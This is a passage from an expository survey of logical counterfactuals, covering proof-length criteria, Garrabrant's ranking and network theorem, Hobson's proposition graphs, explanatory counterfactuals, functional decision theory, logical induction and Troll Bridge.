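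Claims about the counterexample cause a further problem. "Every counterexample has exponent 7" and "no counterexample has exponent 7" are both true, because there are no counterexamples, but given A, the theory can contain only one of them. In the language above, the first takes 41 symbols, and the shortest ways to state the second take 42. If no earlier truth has decided between them, the procedure is therefore more likely to give the result that the exponent would be 7, one of the cases solved long before Wiles. The problem is less likely with exponent 3, because "no counterexample has exponent 3" takes only 30 symbols, and "every counterexample has exponent 3" takes 37.

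These results depend on the notation used for numbers. A different notation could change the verdicts on exponents 3 and 7, although the mathematics would be the same.

### Actions that a program does not take

Garrabrant's procedure, unlike the weaker arithmetics, can start from "the program takes action 1" when the program in fact takes action 2. A few short laws of arithmetic are enough for every finite calculation, and together they refute this antecedent, so every run must reject at least one of them or some other short truth. The longest law is the most likely to be rejected. Simple sums such as 2+2=4 can still be added as separate truths, but a general law of arithmetic usually fails in some case. The procedure therefore chooses which truth to reject by its length, which has little to do with the program.

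It is unclear whether this procedure preserves the right payoff. Suppose an agent takes 5 dollars when it could have taken 10. "The payoff is 5" is true, so the procedure will add it to the theory unless the theory already connects the payoff with the action. The material conditionals "if the agent takes the 10, the payoff is 10" and "if the agent takes the 10, the payoff is 0" are both true and nearly equal in length. The correct one has an advantage only if it follows from general laws and the code of the universe, and the procedure may have discarded one of the laws needed.

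The procedure appears to have no published test or refutation, but the example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* seems to count against it too. In that example, PA has a short proof that action 1 would yield 0, although the intuitive answer is 10 because PA is consistent. The axioms used in the proof and the sentence "PA is consistent" are all true, and together they refute "the agent takes action 1", so the procedure must discard at least one of them. "PA is consistent" is long when written out in arithmetic, because it has to describe what a proof in PA is. It will probably come after the axioms, in which case the procedure discards it and concludes that the payoff would be 0.

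This is a problem for Garrabrant's hope in particular. If short proofs lead to high probabilities, the procedure is likely to give the wrong payoff in Eisenstat's example. If they do not, there is little reason to expect the procedure to get case 1 right.

### Replacing truth

No program can carry out the procedure, because no program can recognise every truth about the natural numbers. Garrabrant suggested two substitutes that would let a program approximate the probabilities.

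One option is to admit a sentence only if it is consistent with PA and the theory so far. The proof of completeness still works, since at least one of B and not-B is always consistent with PA and the theory so far. Cases 2 to 5 should change little, because PA settles them. But the theory could now contradict truths that PA cannot prove. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA and only about one symbol longer than "PA is consistent", so it could enter the theory in an appreciable share of runs. The theory is guaranteed to include the classification of finite simple groups only if PA proves it.

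The other substitute is a complete theory drawn at random from a distribution that a program can approximate, such as Demski's measure with PA's axioms as a starting point. A sentence would count as true if the random theory contained it. Critics have found faults in that distribution, and these would affect the results.

Hahn reports a problem with Demski's process that Paul Christiano, another participant in a December 2013 workshop, first pointed out. Suppose that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated claims are true. Each claim should then have a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process tends to reach claims with short descriptions first, and decides them as if by tossing a fair coin. After about 2·10⁹⁹ tosses it has used up all the false claims it is allowed and has to make the rest true. Claims with short descriptions therefore get a probability of about 0.5. Hahn considers this undesirable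 because the process makes it very probable that simple claims are exceptions to a general trend, even when they have no logical connection to anything else.

Garrabrant's procedure may do something similar even when it uses real truth. Let A be "exactly 90% of the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi are even", which is presumably false. Facts about digits with short descriptions, such as the millionth, tend to enter early and stay unchanged, so the procedure would reach 90% by changing digits that are hard to describe. If the millionth digit is odd, it would probably still be odd under A. This may suit someone who wants to preserve as many simple facts as possible. But A treats all the digits alike, so one might also expect each to be even with a probability of about 0.9.

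*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that a variant of Demski's prior in which random programs list the sentences would fail to learn that a biased coin lands heads 30% of the time. Programs that predict every toss soon make a mistake, and the process eliminates them, even if they predict heads with the right frequency. Programs that make no predictions until late in the sequence survive much longer, and they come to largely determine the probability of the next toss even though their first guesses are uninformed. The argument is a sketch with a gap that the author acknowledges, and the author only suspects that it also applies to Demski's original measure. The fault would not matter for 2+2=4, because PA proves it, but an agent that used the measure to predict the outputs of programs too slow to run would need to learn from frequencies.

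## Dependence between mathematical facts

A proof of A → B does not show whether B depends on A or A depends on B. In the example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a valid proof led from an agent's action back to its causes, and so to the wrong payoff. Causal models avoid this mistake because their arrows point from causes to effects and a change spreads only in the direction of the arrows. Several researchers have tried to find similar arrows between mathematical facts, so that changing one fact would alter the facts that depend on it but not the facts it depends on.

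### A graph for two identical players

Soares and Fallenstein consider such a graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. In an ordinary causal graph, the two players' actions are separate nodes with no arrow between them, so changing the agent's action doesn't change the opponent's. The logical graph adds a node for the program that both players run, with arrows to both actions. Changing the program's output therefore changes both actions, and the comparison is again between a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

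The graph can also represent an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. This requires an extra node for the random element, with an arrow to the opponent's action. Cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance that the opponent copies the agent is above 3/4.

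Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to draw the logical graph, although the calculation is easy once it is drawn. Even a causal graph needs a single node for an action that consists of the activity of many transistors. A logical graph must also separate algorithms from the machines that run them. Recognising every copy of the agent's algorithm is still not enough when the opponent only matches the agent most of the time.

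The other obstacle is determining how a change spreads. If the opponent's code simply copies the agent's output, it is clear how a change in that output affects the opponent. But another program might base its decision on a rough model of the agent, or its output might correlate with the agent's even though its code never mentions the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no account of how the change should affect such programs. The same question arises for theorems. Conditional 1, for example, concerns whether the modularity theorem, which does not mention Fermat's equation, would fail if Fermat's theorem did.

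### Rankings, networks and cycles

Garrabrant proved a result about what any such graph can achieve in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*. In this result, a world is any set of arithmetical sentences, consistent or not, and the actual world is the set of all true ones. C(A) is the world that would be actual if A were true. Garrabrant assumes only that C(A) contains A and that C(A) is the actual world if A is in fact true. He then compares two ways of producing C:

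- **A ranking.** Every world has a score, and C(A) is the world with the highest score among those that contain A. Lewis's closest worlds work like this.
- **A network.** Every sentence has a place in a directed graph without loops. If C(A) and the actual world disagree about B, a path of arrows must lead from A to B, and the two worlds must disagree about every sentence on the path. Sentences that share a place must lead to the same world.

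Garrabrant proves that three conditions are equivalent: C comes from some ranking, C fits some network, and C has no "nontrivial cycle". In the simplest such cycle, A would be true if B were and B would be true if A were, so C(A) and C(B) both contain both sentences, but they are different worlds. A ranking would have to score C(A) above C(B), because C(A) is the best world containing A, and C(B) above C(A), because C(B) is the best world containing B. A network would need a path from A to B and another back, forming a loop. For the converse, Garrabrant ranks C(A) above C(B) whenever C(B) contains A and is a different world. Without nontrivial cycles, these comparisons are never circular.

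A single genuine cycle among the correct counterfactuals would therefore refute both approaches. Garrabrant leaves open whether one exists. Equivalent theorems might supply one, but theorems that trivially reword each other give only trivial cycles. For example, Fermat's theorem would be false if its version for fractions were false, and vice versa, but both suppositions should lead to the same world. Fermat's theorem and the modularity theorem do not form a cycle either. According to conditional 1, some elliptic curve would not be modular if Fermat's theorem were false. But if some elliptic curve were not modular, Fermat's theorem might still be true, because the non-modular curve need not come from a counterexample to Fermat's theorem.

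A better candidate is a rewording in terms of curves. Fermat's theorem is false if and only if there is an elliptic curve

Y² = X(X − u)(X + v)

where u, v and u + v are all positive n-th powers for the same n greater than 2. Someone who supposes that Fermat's theorem is false may follow Frey and Ribet and conclude that this curve would not be modular. Someone who instead supposes that there is one more elliptic curve than we thought, with this equation, may conclude that it would be modular, as all elliptic curves over the rationals are. To accept both conclusions is to accept a nontrivial cycle. However, the two antecedents differ only by a definition, so such a person has more likely changed their mind about what to hold fixed. If closeness between impossible worlds depends on context, as Nolan thinks, each context could have its own ranking without a cycle.

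The absence of cycles is also a weak requirement. Vacuism meets it, since it sends every false antecedent to the world that contains all sentences. A ranking gives this result if it puts the actual world first and the world of all sentences second. Garrabrant's theorem therefore gives no reason to reject "if Fermat's theorem were false, 2+2 would be 5". The network that Garrabrant constructs from a ranking is uninformative too. It puts all truths in one node, with an arrow to it from every other node, so any false supposition could overturn any truth.

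A commenter on the post recalled Judea Pearl's criticism that Lewis's ranking of worlds is too arbitrary. In causal models, the arrows come from the structure of the problem, and a ranking follows from them. According to a later reply, if C gives probabilities instead of definite worlds, one can still derive a ranking from a network, but the reverse may not be possible.

### Arrows from proofs

Another commenter suggested taking the arrows from the proofs found by a theorem-proving program. Each theorem would get an arrow from every premise in the last step of the first proof the program finds for it. If we suppose that a theorem is false, only that theorem and whatever the program derived from it can change.

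Suppose the program proves Fermat's theorem by the known route. The criterion rejects conditional 3, because the program did not derive 2+2=4 from Fermat's theorem. But it also rejects conditional 1. The program derived Fermat's theorem from modularity, so modularity would still hold if the theorem failed. The verdict on conditional 4 depends on the order of the proofs. The known proof first establishes the theorem for odd prime exponents and for fourth powers, then derives the full theorem from these cases. Under the criterion, both cases would therefore still hold if Fermat's theorem failed, although together they imply it. The criterion would give the opposite verdict for a program that proved the full theorem first.

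The commenter also noticed that the graph has no place for false sentences, such as "some elliptic curve is not modular". One could run the program from a false assumption to find places for them, but it would eventually reach a contradiction and prove everything. The commenter also wanted a general claim to fail when we suppose that it has a counterexample, even if the program did not derive the claim from its instances. In the graph, however, Fermat's last theorem remains true when we suppose that 3³+4³=5³, because its proof does not go through individual sums.

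Proofs also contain steps with several premises. B follows from A and A → B together, but an arrow joins only two sentences. One remedy is a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several sentences at once. Donald Hobson's series *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* (2019) instead reformulates logic so that each step has only one premise. Its rules state that two expressions are equivalent, and one may replace either with the other inside a larger expression. With ⊤ for "true" and ⊥ for "false", the rules include:

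- α ≡ ¬¬α
- α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α
- ⊥ ∧ α ≡ ⊥
- ¬α ∨ α ≡ ⊤

Every expression is a point in an infinite graph, and an edge joins two expressions if one replacement turns the first into the second. A proof is then a walk from ⊤ to the theorem. For arithmetic, Hobson adds rules such as Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β and 0 < Sα ≡ ⊤, where S means "the successor of". Read from right to left, this walk proves that 2 is less than 3:

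SS0 < SSS0 ≡ S0 < SS0 ≡ 0 < S0 ≡ ⊤

To use two premises, one joins them with "and". For example, the rules turn A ∧ (A → B) into A ∧ B in about ten steps. Hobson also sketches an argument that any computer-checkable proof system can be converted into such a graph.

Hobson intended the series to lead to counterfactuals based on something similar to proof length, but its three parts end before defining them. An obvious way to continue is to count steps. If B follows from A, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so one can compare the number of steps in the walk from A to "A and B" with the number in the walk from A to "A and not B".

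For the Fermat conditionals, this is essentially Garrabrant's comparison of proof lengths. If A is "Fermat's theorem is false", then "A and 2+2=5" is a few steps from ⊥, so a walk from A to it amounts to a proof of Fermat's theorem. The criterion therefore rejects conditional 3. As before, it accepts conditional 4 and leaves conditional 1 uncertain. Because the edges have no direction, a short walk can also lead from an effect back to its cause.

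Hobson's last part addresses the worry that the length of a walk depends on the choice of rules. In one simple system, *a* adds 1, *b* subtracts 1, and a rule reduces a(b(x)) to x in one step. In another, *f*, *g* and *h* in effect add 2, subtract 3 and add 5. Adding 1 is then written f(f(g(x))) and subtracting 1 is written f(g(x)), and Hobson's derivation takes four steps to cancel the two. The systems express the same facts, but the walks between them differ in length. Hobson defines precisely when two systems are translations of each other in this way, and hopes to average over all equivalent systems, giving simpler ones more weight. This would reduce the effect of adding modularity as an axiom, because the longer list of rules would get less weight. But a genuinely short proof of modularity could still reverse the result for conditional 1.

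A later forum post tried to give Hobson's graph a direction by cutting it. In a causal model, one changes a single node, but changing a single sentence has little effect here because proofs can go round it, for instance through its double negation. The post's proposal is as follows:

1. Choose a set of sentences such that every proof of the consequent passes through the set. The set must not contain the consequent itself or any sentence that it could do without.
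2. Block the steps that lead into the set, or to the negations of its members, from sentences provable without it.
3. For each member of the set, add either that sentence or its negation as a new starting point.
4. If no walk now leads from ⊤ to a contradiction, accept the consequent if a walk leads to it, and accept its negation if a walk leads there.

To find out whether modularity would fail, one would have to interrupt every proof of the modularity theorem, and so decide in advance which steps of those proofs to give up. Finding out whether 2+2 would still be 4 would also require interrupting every proof of that, although the failure of Fermat's theorem should not affect those proofs. The post gives no way to choose the set from a single antecedent, and suggests that the antecedent alone may not determine a unique answer. It also suggests that the idea might explain why logical induction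 often gives intuitive answers if stopped early. If the antecedent is closer to the consequent than to the axioms, the search may connect the antecedent to the consequent before it finds an independent proof of the consequent.

### Explanation instead of proof

One could also base the arrows on which facts explain which others. According to a common philosophical theory, Suzy's throw explains why a window broke if the window would not have broken without the throw. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have extended this theory to mathematical facts. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes their proposal and raises three problems for it.

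Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's best-known example concerns North American cicadas, some of which have a 13-year life cycle. A 15-year cycle would coincide regularly with predators that have cycles of 1, 3, 5 or 15 years. Because 13 is prime, a 13-year cycle coincides regularly only with cycles of 1 or 13 years. They conclude that if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. To evaluate such conditionals, they change the fact in question, keep as much of the rest of mathematics as they can without contradiction, and trace the effects.

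To make 13 composite, they replace multiplication with an operation ×* that gives 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise behaves as usual. Kasirzadeh's first problem is that such changes lead to contradictions:

2 ×* (2 ×* 3) = 2 ×* 6 = 13

(2 ×* 2) ×* 3 = 4 ×* 3 = 12

Kasirzadeh treats these as the same product and derives 12 = 13. But the operation itself is consistent and only breaks the law that one can move the brackets in a product. The example still supports Kasirzadeh's broader complaint that the change affects more than 13. The usual rule for calculating 2 × 6, which adds 2 to 2 × 5, also fails, and prime factors no longer determine a number. Logics that tolerate some contradictions do not solve the problem by themselves, since someone would still have to show that "13 is both prime and not prime" is one of the harmless ones.

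In later work, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley distinguish "upstream" facts, on which a given fact depends, from "downstream" facts, which depend on it. They hold the upstream facts fixed as far as possible. For example, the product of three consecutive positive integers is divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even and one is divisible by 3. Suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 were even. A product is even only if one of its factors is, so their product would be odd and 6 would not divide it. Kasirzadeh objects that 504 = 252 × 2 is presumably upstream of the fact that 504 is even. If we keep that equation while supposing that 504 is not even, then 252 × 2 is not divisible by 2, which is absurd.

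This distinction handles conditional 3 well, since simple sums are presumably upstream of Fermat's theorem. It gets conditional 4 right if the theorem and its trivial rewordings count as a single fact. Conditional 1 is harder, for the same reason as Eisenstat's example. Modularity seems to be upstream of Fermat's theorem, but Frey's curve seems to be downstream of a counterexample to the theorem. A theory of explanation would have to settle which order matters, and whether the answer would change if someone proved Fermat's theorem without modularity.

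Kasirzadeh's second problem concerns tracing the effects. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley argue that the cicadas would not change their cycle if 13 had the factors 19 and 23, because ecological limits rule out predators with such long cycles. Kasirzadeh replies that ecology then determines the answer, not the change in arithmetic. This objection seems weak, since ordinary counterfactuals also rely on background facts, such as the presence of oxygen when one strikes a match. A different example raises a more serious problem. If 13 had only the factor 1, it would not be prime, but the cicadas would keep their 13-year cycle because it would coincide with even fewer predators' cycles. Kasirzadeh objects to the example of three consecutive numbers for the opposite reason, that the consequent follows too directly to leave any effects to trace. Conditional 1 avoids this objection because Ribet's argument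 is long and leads to a different subject.

The last problem is that these conditionals seem to add nothing to the explanation. People can investigate what happens when Suzy does not throw the rock, but not what would happen if 13 were composite. They can get the answer that the cicadas would change their cycle by giving 13 the factors 2 and 6, or the answer that they would not by leaving it only the factor 1. Kasirzadeh argues that the second change may be smaller, since it removes one factor instead of adding two, and suspects that Baron, Colyvan and Ripley chose the first because it gives the expected answer. On Kasirzadeh's view, the primes explain the cicadas' cycles by ruling out alternatives. Ecology limits the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and only 13 and 17 are optimal in that range.

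In an online exchange, two participants compared the supposition that the modularity theorem is false with a historical conditional, "If Lincoln were not assassinated, he would not have been impeached". One took the Lincoln conditional to be about how many leaders who resembled Lincoln and did not die early served out their terms. This reading is harder to apply to the modularity theorem, whose falsity would seem to change the basics of mathematics. The other participant thought the conditional could be about Lincoln himself and that causal networks explain it adequately, but knew of no principled network for theorems, only a loose habit of thinking about mathematics as if it had causes.

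### What functional decision theory needs

Functional decision theory depends directly on such a network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed that an agent should ask what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an action a in a form equivalent to

Σₛ P(s ‖ the algorithm outputs a) · V(a, s).

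Here V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would hold if X were true. Causal decision theory uses the same formula, but with "the agent does a" in place of "the algorithm outputs a". In Newcomb's problem, the functional theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the predictor would have foreseen the algorithm's output. But if "the algorithm" means a particular mathematical function, its output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Kocurek says that Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a theory of such suppositions as their proposal's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

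The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory" for a journal and criticized it in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. If we reason as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, anything follows from supposing that the algorithm gave a different output, including that the closed box in Newcomb's problem contains both a million dollars and nothing. If we instead stay certain of elementary arithmetic, we are certain of facts that together refute the supposition, so our degrees of belief are no longer probabilities.

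Schwarz also asks how far the change should spread. The theory may in fact recommend B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose instead that it recommends A in the first, does it still recommend B′ in the second? If not, an agent might choose an action because of its advantages in a completely different situation. In another example, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable. Their father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, so the theory recommends having them. Defenders might accept this verdict, but it depends heavily on which arrows lead from the algorithm's node, and here one leads to the father's decision.

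Schwarz asks why an agent should not suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is possible, instead of supposing that its algorithm outputs A, which may be impossible. Kocurek develops this idea by distinguishing two meanings of "my decision algorithm". If the phrase means whatever algorithm the agent uses, the output could have been different because the agent could have used a different algorithm. The supposition is impossible only if the phrase refers to the particular function that the agent actually uses. Given some modest further assumptions, the two meanings lead to the same calculation only if the agent is certain that it would use that function whatever the output. Kocurek thinks people rarely have this certainty, because they do not know their own algorithms, but artificial agents with access to their source code may have it.

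Kocurek argues that the possible supposition still gives the recommendations that supporters want in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has evidence about which algorithm the agent uses. It also works for two programs copied from the same file, if we imagine that the file was different. But suppose two programmers independently wrote identical programs. If one had written a different program, the other would presumably still have written the same one. To conclude that both programs would defect if one did, we need the impossible supposition about their shared function.

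Kocurek thinks even this supposition is manageable. To answer the worry about probabilities, he separates the agent's own "not" and "and" from the classical ones that a theorist uses to state the laws of probability. An agent can then suppose "A and not A" by giving its words an unusual meaning, while the theorist's description of its beliefs still obeys those laws. This approach, which he and Jerzak developed for logic, has the same difficulty here as with Fermat's theorem, because it does not determine which reinterpretation to consider when we suppose that a program that outputs "cooperate" outputs "defect" instead. Kocurek accepts that the choice depends on context and that the problem is not fully solved.

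He also doubts that a single graph or ranking of worlds would suit every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs or rankings lead to high payoffs in typical problems. They would then not need to find the true order of dependence between mathematical facts. But like the proof-based agent that never took the 10 dollars, an agent with a faulty graph may never see the payoff that would reveal its mistake, unless it sometimes experiments or can watch similar agents choose differently.

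## Criteria relative to a reasoner

In 1990, nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Harvey Friedman interpreted talk of the theorem being false as an expression of this ignorance, and Eisenstat considered a similar defence of the proof-length conjecture. Several proposals base a criterion on this idea, so a logical counterfactual can be good for one reasoner and bad for another. Some of these criteria depend on what the reasoner knows, and others on how well the reasoner decides.

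### What the reasoner does not know

The simplest version is an epistemic criterion from a short forum post:

A logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if the agent does not know its antecedent to be false.

Only explicit knowledge counts, meaning what the agent has already worked out or could work out with trivial effort. The post's example is the number 3871. Someone who has not tried to factorise it may suppose that it is prime and conclude, for instance, that 11613, which is 3 × 3871, has only four divisors. Once they discover that 3871 is 7 × 7 × 79, they drop the supposition and whatever rested on it. The post's author argues that this avoids explosion, because the agent never reasons from something it knows to be false.

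This criterion determines which antecedents an agent can suppose, but not what would follow from them. In 1990 it allowed people to suppose that Fermat's theorem was false, but left open whether 2+2 would then be 4 or 5. An obvious addition is to let the agent conclude whatever it can derive from the supposition and what it already knows. In 1990 this gave the usual verdict on all six Fermat conditionals. Mathematicians knew Ribet's argument but had no proof of modularity, so they could conclude that some elliptic curve would not be modular (case 1). They knew the small sums in cases 2, 3 and 5, could derive the rewording in case 4, and had no reason to doubt the classification of finite simple groups in case 6.

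However, the verdict on case 1 depended on the order of discovery. If Wiles had proved modularity before Ribet found his argument, mathematicians would have kept modularity under the supposition. Ribet's argument would then have refuted the supposition itself, and case 1 would never have passed.

Since 1995, the criterion has ruled out supposing that Fermat's theorem is false, at least for anyone who has heard of Wiles's proof. For them, it no longer accepts any of the six conditionals, even the one about 2+2=4, so it doesn't distinguish case 2 from case 3. Vacuism doesn't distinguish them either, because it accepts every such conditional. If someone proved P≠NP, the criterion would also stop accepting "If P=NP, encryption would fail", although the argument for that conditional would be as good as before.

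Computer scientists also reason from suppositions that they have known for decades to be impossible. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, compares two conditionals that begin "if the validity problem were algorithmically decidable". The validity problem is to determine whether a sentence of first-order logic is true in every model, and no algorithm solves it. Jenny considers it true that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever stops, would then be decidable too, but false that arithmetical truth would be. For each program, one can write a sentence that is valid exactly if the program halts, so a device that could tell whether any given sentence is valid would solve the halting problem, but it would not be enough to decide which arithmetical sentences are true. One can see this while knowing that the validity problem is undecidable, so ignorance of the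 antecedent's falsity cannot be a general requirement.

The criterion fits deliberation better. An agent that is still computing its decision does not know the result, so it may consider each possible output. Once it has decided, it may no longer consider the alternatives. But it can still draw the wrong conclusion from an output it is allowed to consider. In Eisenstat's first counterexample, PA does not refute "the agent takes action 1", so an agent that reasons in PA may suppose it. PA then proves that the payoff would be 0, when it should be 10.

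### Forgetting on purpose

Someone who knows Wiles's proof can still imagine not knowing it. Another participant in these discussions also thinks that logical counterfactuals depend on knowledge, and uses this idea in a theory of decisions. His example is a game in which two players choose between A and B, and a predictor foresees that both will choose A. The first player learns that the second will choose A, and the second learns that both will make the same choice. Both statements are true, but the first player will treat the second's choice as fixed, while the second will treat the first's choice as following their own.

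If we specify an agent and its surroundings completely, only one action is consistent with the description. The proposal is to forget facts about the agent until several consistent possibilities remain, and to compare those. Suppose the agent's decision function f outputs a. To consider b, one finds a similar function f′ that outputs b and substitutes it wherever the surroundings depend on f, rather than supposing that f itself outputs b.

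This approach easily handles the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. An agent that knows it maximises its payoff can infer that it takes the 10, which leaves no alternative to compare. So it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability p and the 10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. No spurious proof can interfere, because every value of p is consistent with what the agent remembers.

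In a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, we have to forget more. The predictor puts a million dollars in the box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave a second box with $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box. If we forget that the box is full, two possibilities remain: an agent that takes one box and gets a million, and an agent that takes both and gets $1,000 because the first is empty. The first agent does better. But to predict what the second agent would do with a full box, the predictor has to consider a situation that agent can never be in. Under the proposal, the predictor can give the agent an input that represents this impossible situation and observe the response.

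The proposal does not yet specify how similar f′ must be to f, or what to forget when there are several options. For Fermat's theorem, this choice decides case 1. If we forget Wiles's proof of modularity but remember Ribet's argument, some elliptic curve would not be modular, whereas if we forget Ribet's argument instead, all would be. Forgetting a proof also doesn't make the theorem's failure consistent with PA. That would require giving up some of PA's axioms, and we would again have to choose which weaker arithmetic to use.

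*The Nature of Counterfactuals* explores the possibility that counterfactuals, or something very like them, are too basic for us to define in other terms. This would explain why it is hard to decide what to forget without already judging what would have stayed the same. It reports a definite gain in understanding counterfactuals, but no clear way to turn that into a concrete theory.

### Prices before a refutation

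A reasoner can also be more or less confident in a mathematical sentence before anyone proves or refutes it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these levels of confidence as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. Each day, a separate program reports more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares using strategies that are continuous functions of the prices.

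*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. "Efficiently computable" can mean that the trader computes each day's orders in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting as possible any outcome that the theorems reported so far do not rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that sets the prices in such a market.

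Efficient traders can profit from any lasting pattern, so market prices often reflect a pattern long before the market can check the individual cases. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict certain remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy these shares repeatedly and make money on average.

The conditional price of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A, or 1 if "A and B" is priced at least as high as A. Let A be "Fermat's Last Theorem is false", and suppose its price is 20 cents in a market with the knowledge of 1990. This price and those below are invented.

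| Consequent B | Price of "A and B", in cents | Conditional price of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some elliptic curve is not modular | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 2. 2+2=4 | 19.9 | 0.995 |
| 3. 2+2=5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 4. A trivial rewording is false | 19.8 | 0.99 |
| 5. 3³+4³=5³ | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 6. The classification of finite simple groups holds | 19.6 | 0.98 |

These are the usual verdicts. Traders who know Ribet's argument would sell shares in "Fermat's theorem is false and every elliptic curve is modular" until the price is close to zero, which raises the conditional price in case 1. Nobody knows of a connection between Fermat's theorem and the classification, so supposing A hardly changes the classification's price.

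Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. After the proof, which they date to 1994, the principle of explosion also gives the answers that 1=2 and that √2 is rational. They find the first answer more reasonable and expect a market to give answers like it if the proof takes a long time to arrive. They can't guarantee this, because the price of A eventually goes to zero.

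Conditional prices become easy to distort as the price of A falls, which is partly why *Counterfactual Induction* keeps separate prices for each supposition. If the price of A reaches zero, the definition gives every sentence a conditional price of 1, so 2+2=4 and 2+2=5 are both certain given A. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this value because it simplifies their proofs, and they note that the principle of explosion could justify it.

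*Logical Induction* also proves that the conditional prices given A form a logical inductor for the original axioms with A added. This guarantee is empty if A contradicts the axioms, because the reported theorems and A then eventually rule out every outcome. No trader's possible gains can grow after that, so no trader exploits the market, whatever its prices.

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee the earlier verdicts either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can change all the prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the market will still be a logical inductor. Since a refutation of A arrives after finitely many days, one could replace all the prices in the table with absurd ones. A sensible market may give the right verdicts, but the definition alone does not imply any verdict on a Fermat conditional on any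 particular day.

Using the prices from before the refutation requires choosing a day. On an early day the prices might not yet reflect Ribet's argument, and on a late day the price of A might already be close to zero. An agent that must act by a deadline at least has a reason to use that day's prices. It can also keep the price of each action away from zero by occasionally acting at random, which gives it some experience of every action. Nobody can do the same with Fermat's theorem, because it can't be made to fail.

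### Troll Bridge

Conditional probabilities can mislead an agent even if it gives every action a positive probability. In the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge*, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, and not because crossing has the higher expected payoff. As long as the agent's logic is sound, the chicken rule never applies, so crossing should be safe. But the agent's logic can carry out the following argument:

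1. Suppose the logic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It did not do so by comparing expected payoffs, because crossing would have had an expected payoff of −10, against 0 for staying off. So it crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. Dropping the second supposition, we find that if the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
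5. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent's expected payoff given that it crosses is therefore −10, so it does not cross. It misses a payoff of 10 because it correctly calculates this expectation from a valid proof, not because of small errors in its probabilities.

Random exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. *Troll Bridge* describes an exploring agent that faces the problem repeatedly and takes its probabilities from a logical inductor. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but it eventually finds the proof and stops crossing. The post omits the derivation for this version, and some readers doubt the result. One pointed out that an agent with limited time can find only finitely many proofs, while Löb's theorem concerns everything a theory proves. Another suggested working out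 what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross.

### Demski's middle position

If conditional expectations mislead the agent, it could judge actions by counterfactual expectations that it calculates separately. Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for doing this. Demski was sceptical for a long time, because nobody could define the correct logical counterfactuals. In April 2021 he explained in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* why he no longer thought such a definition was necessary. He compared the problem with the origins of probability theory. People trying to find the one correct degree of belief for every situation would have made little progress. It was more useful to let beliefs be subjective and look for the rules that make them coherent, such as that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

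In the most permissive theory of this kind, counterfactual beliefs obey hardly any rule except this one:

If B would be true if A were true, and A is true, then B is true.

An agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action, and the rule requires the result to match the counterfactual. But when the antecedent A is false, any consequent B satisfies the rule. The rule therefore permits any set of verdicts on the Fermat conditionals, including one on which 2+2 would be 5.

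Demski rejects the permissive theory for decisions too. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, it would accept bets that together guarantee it a loss. Eisenstat came to accept this argument.

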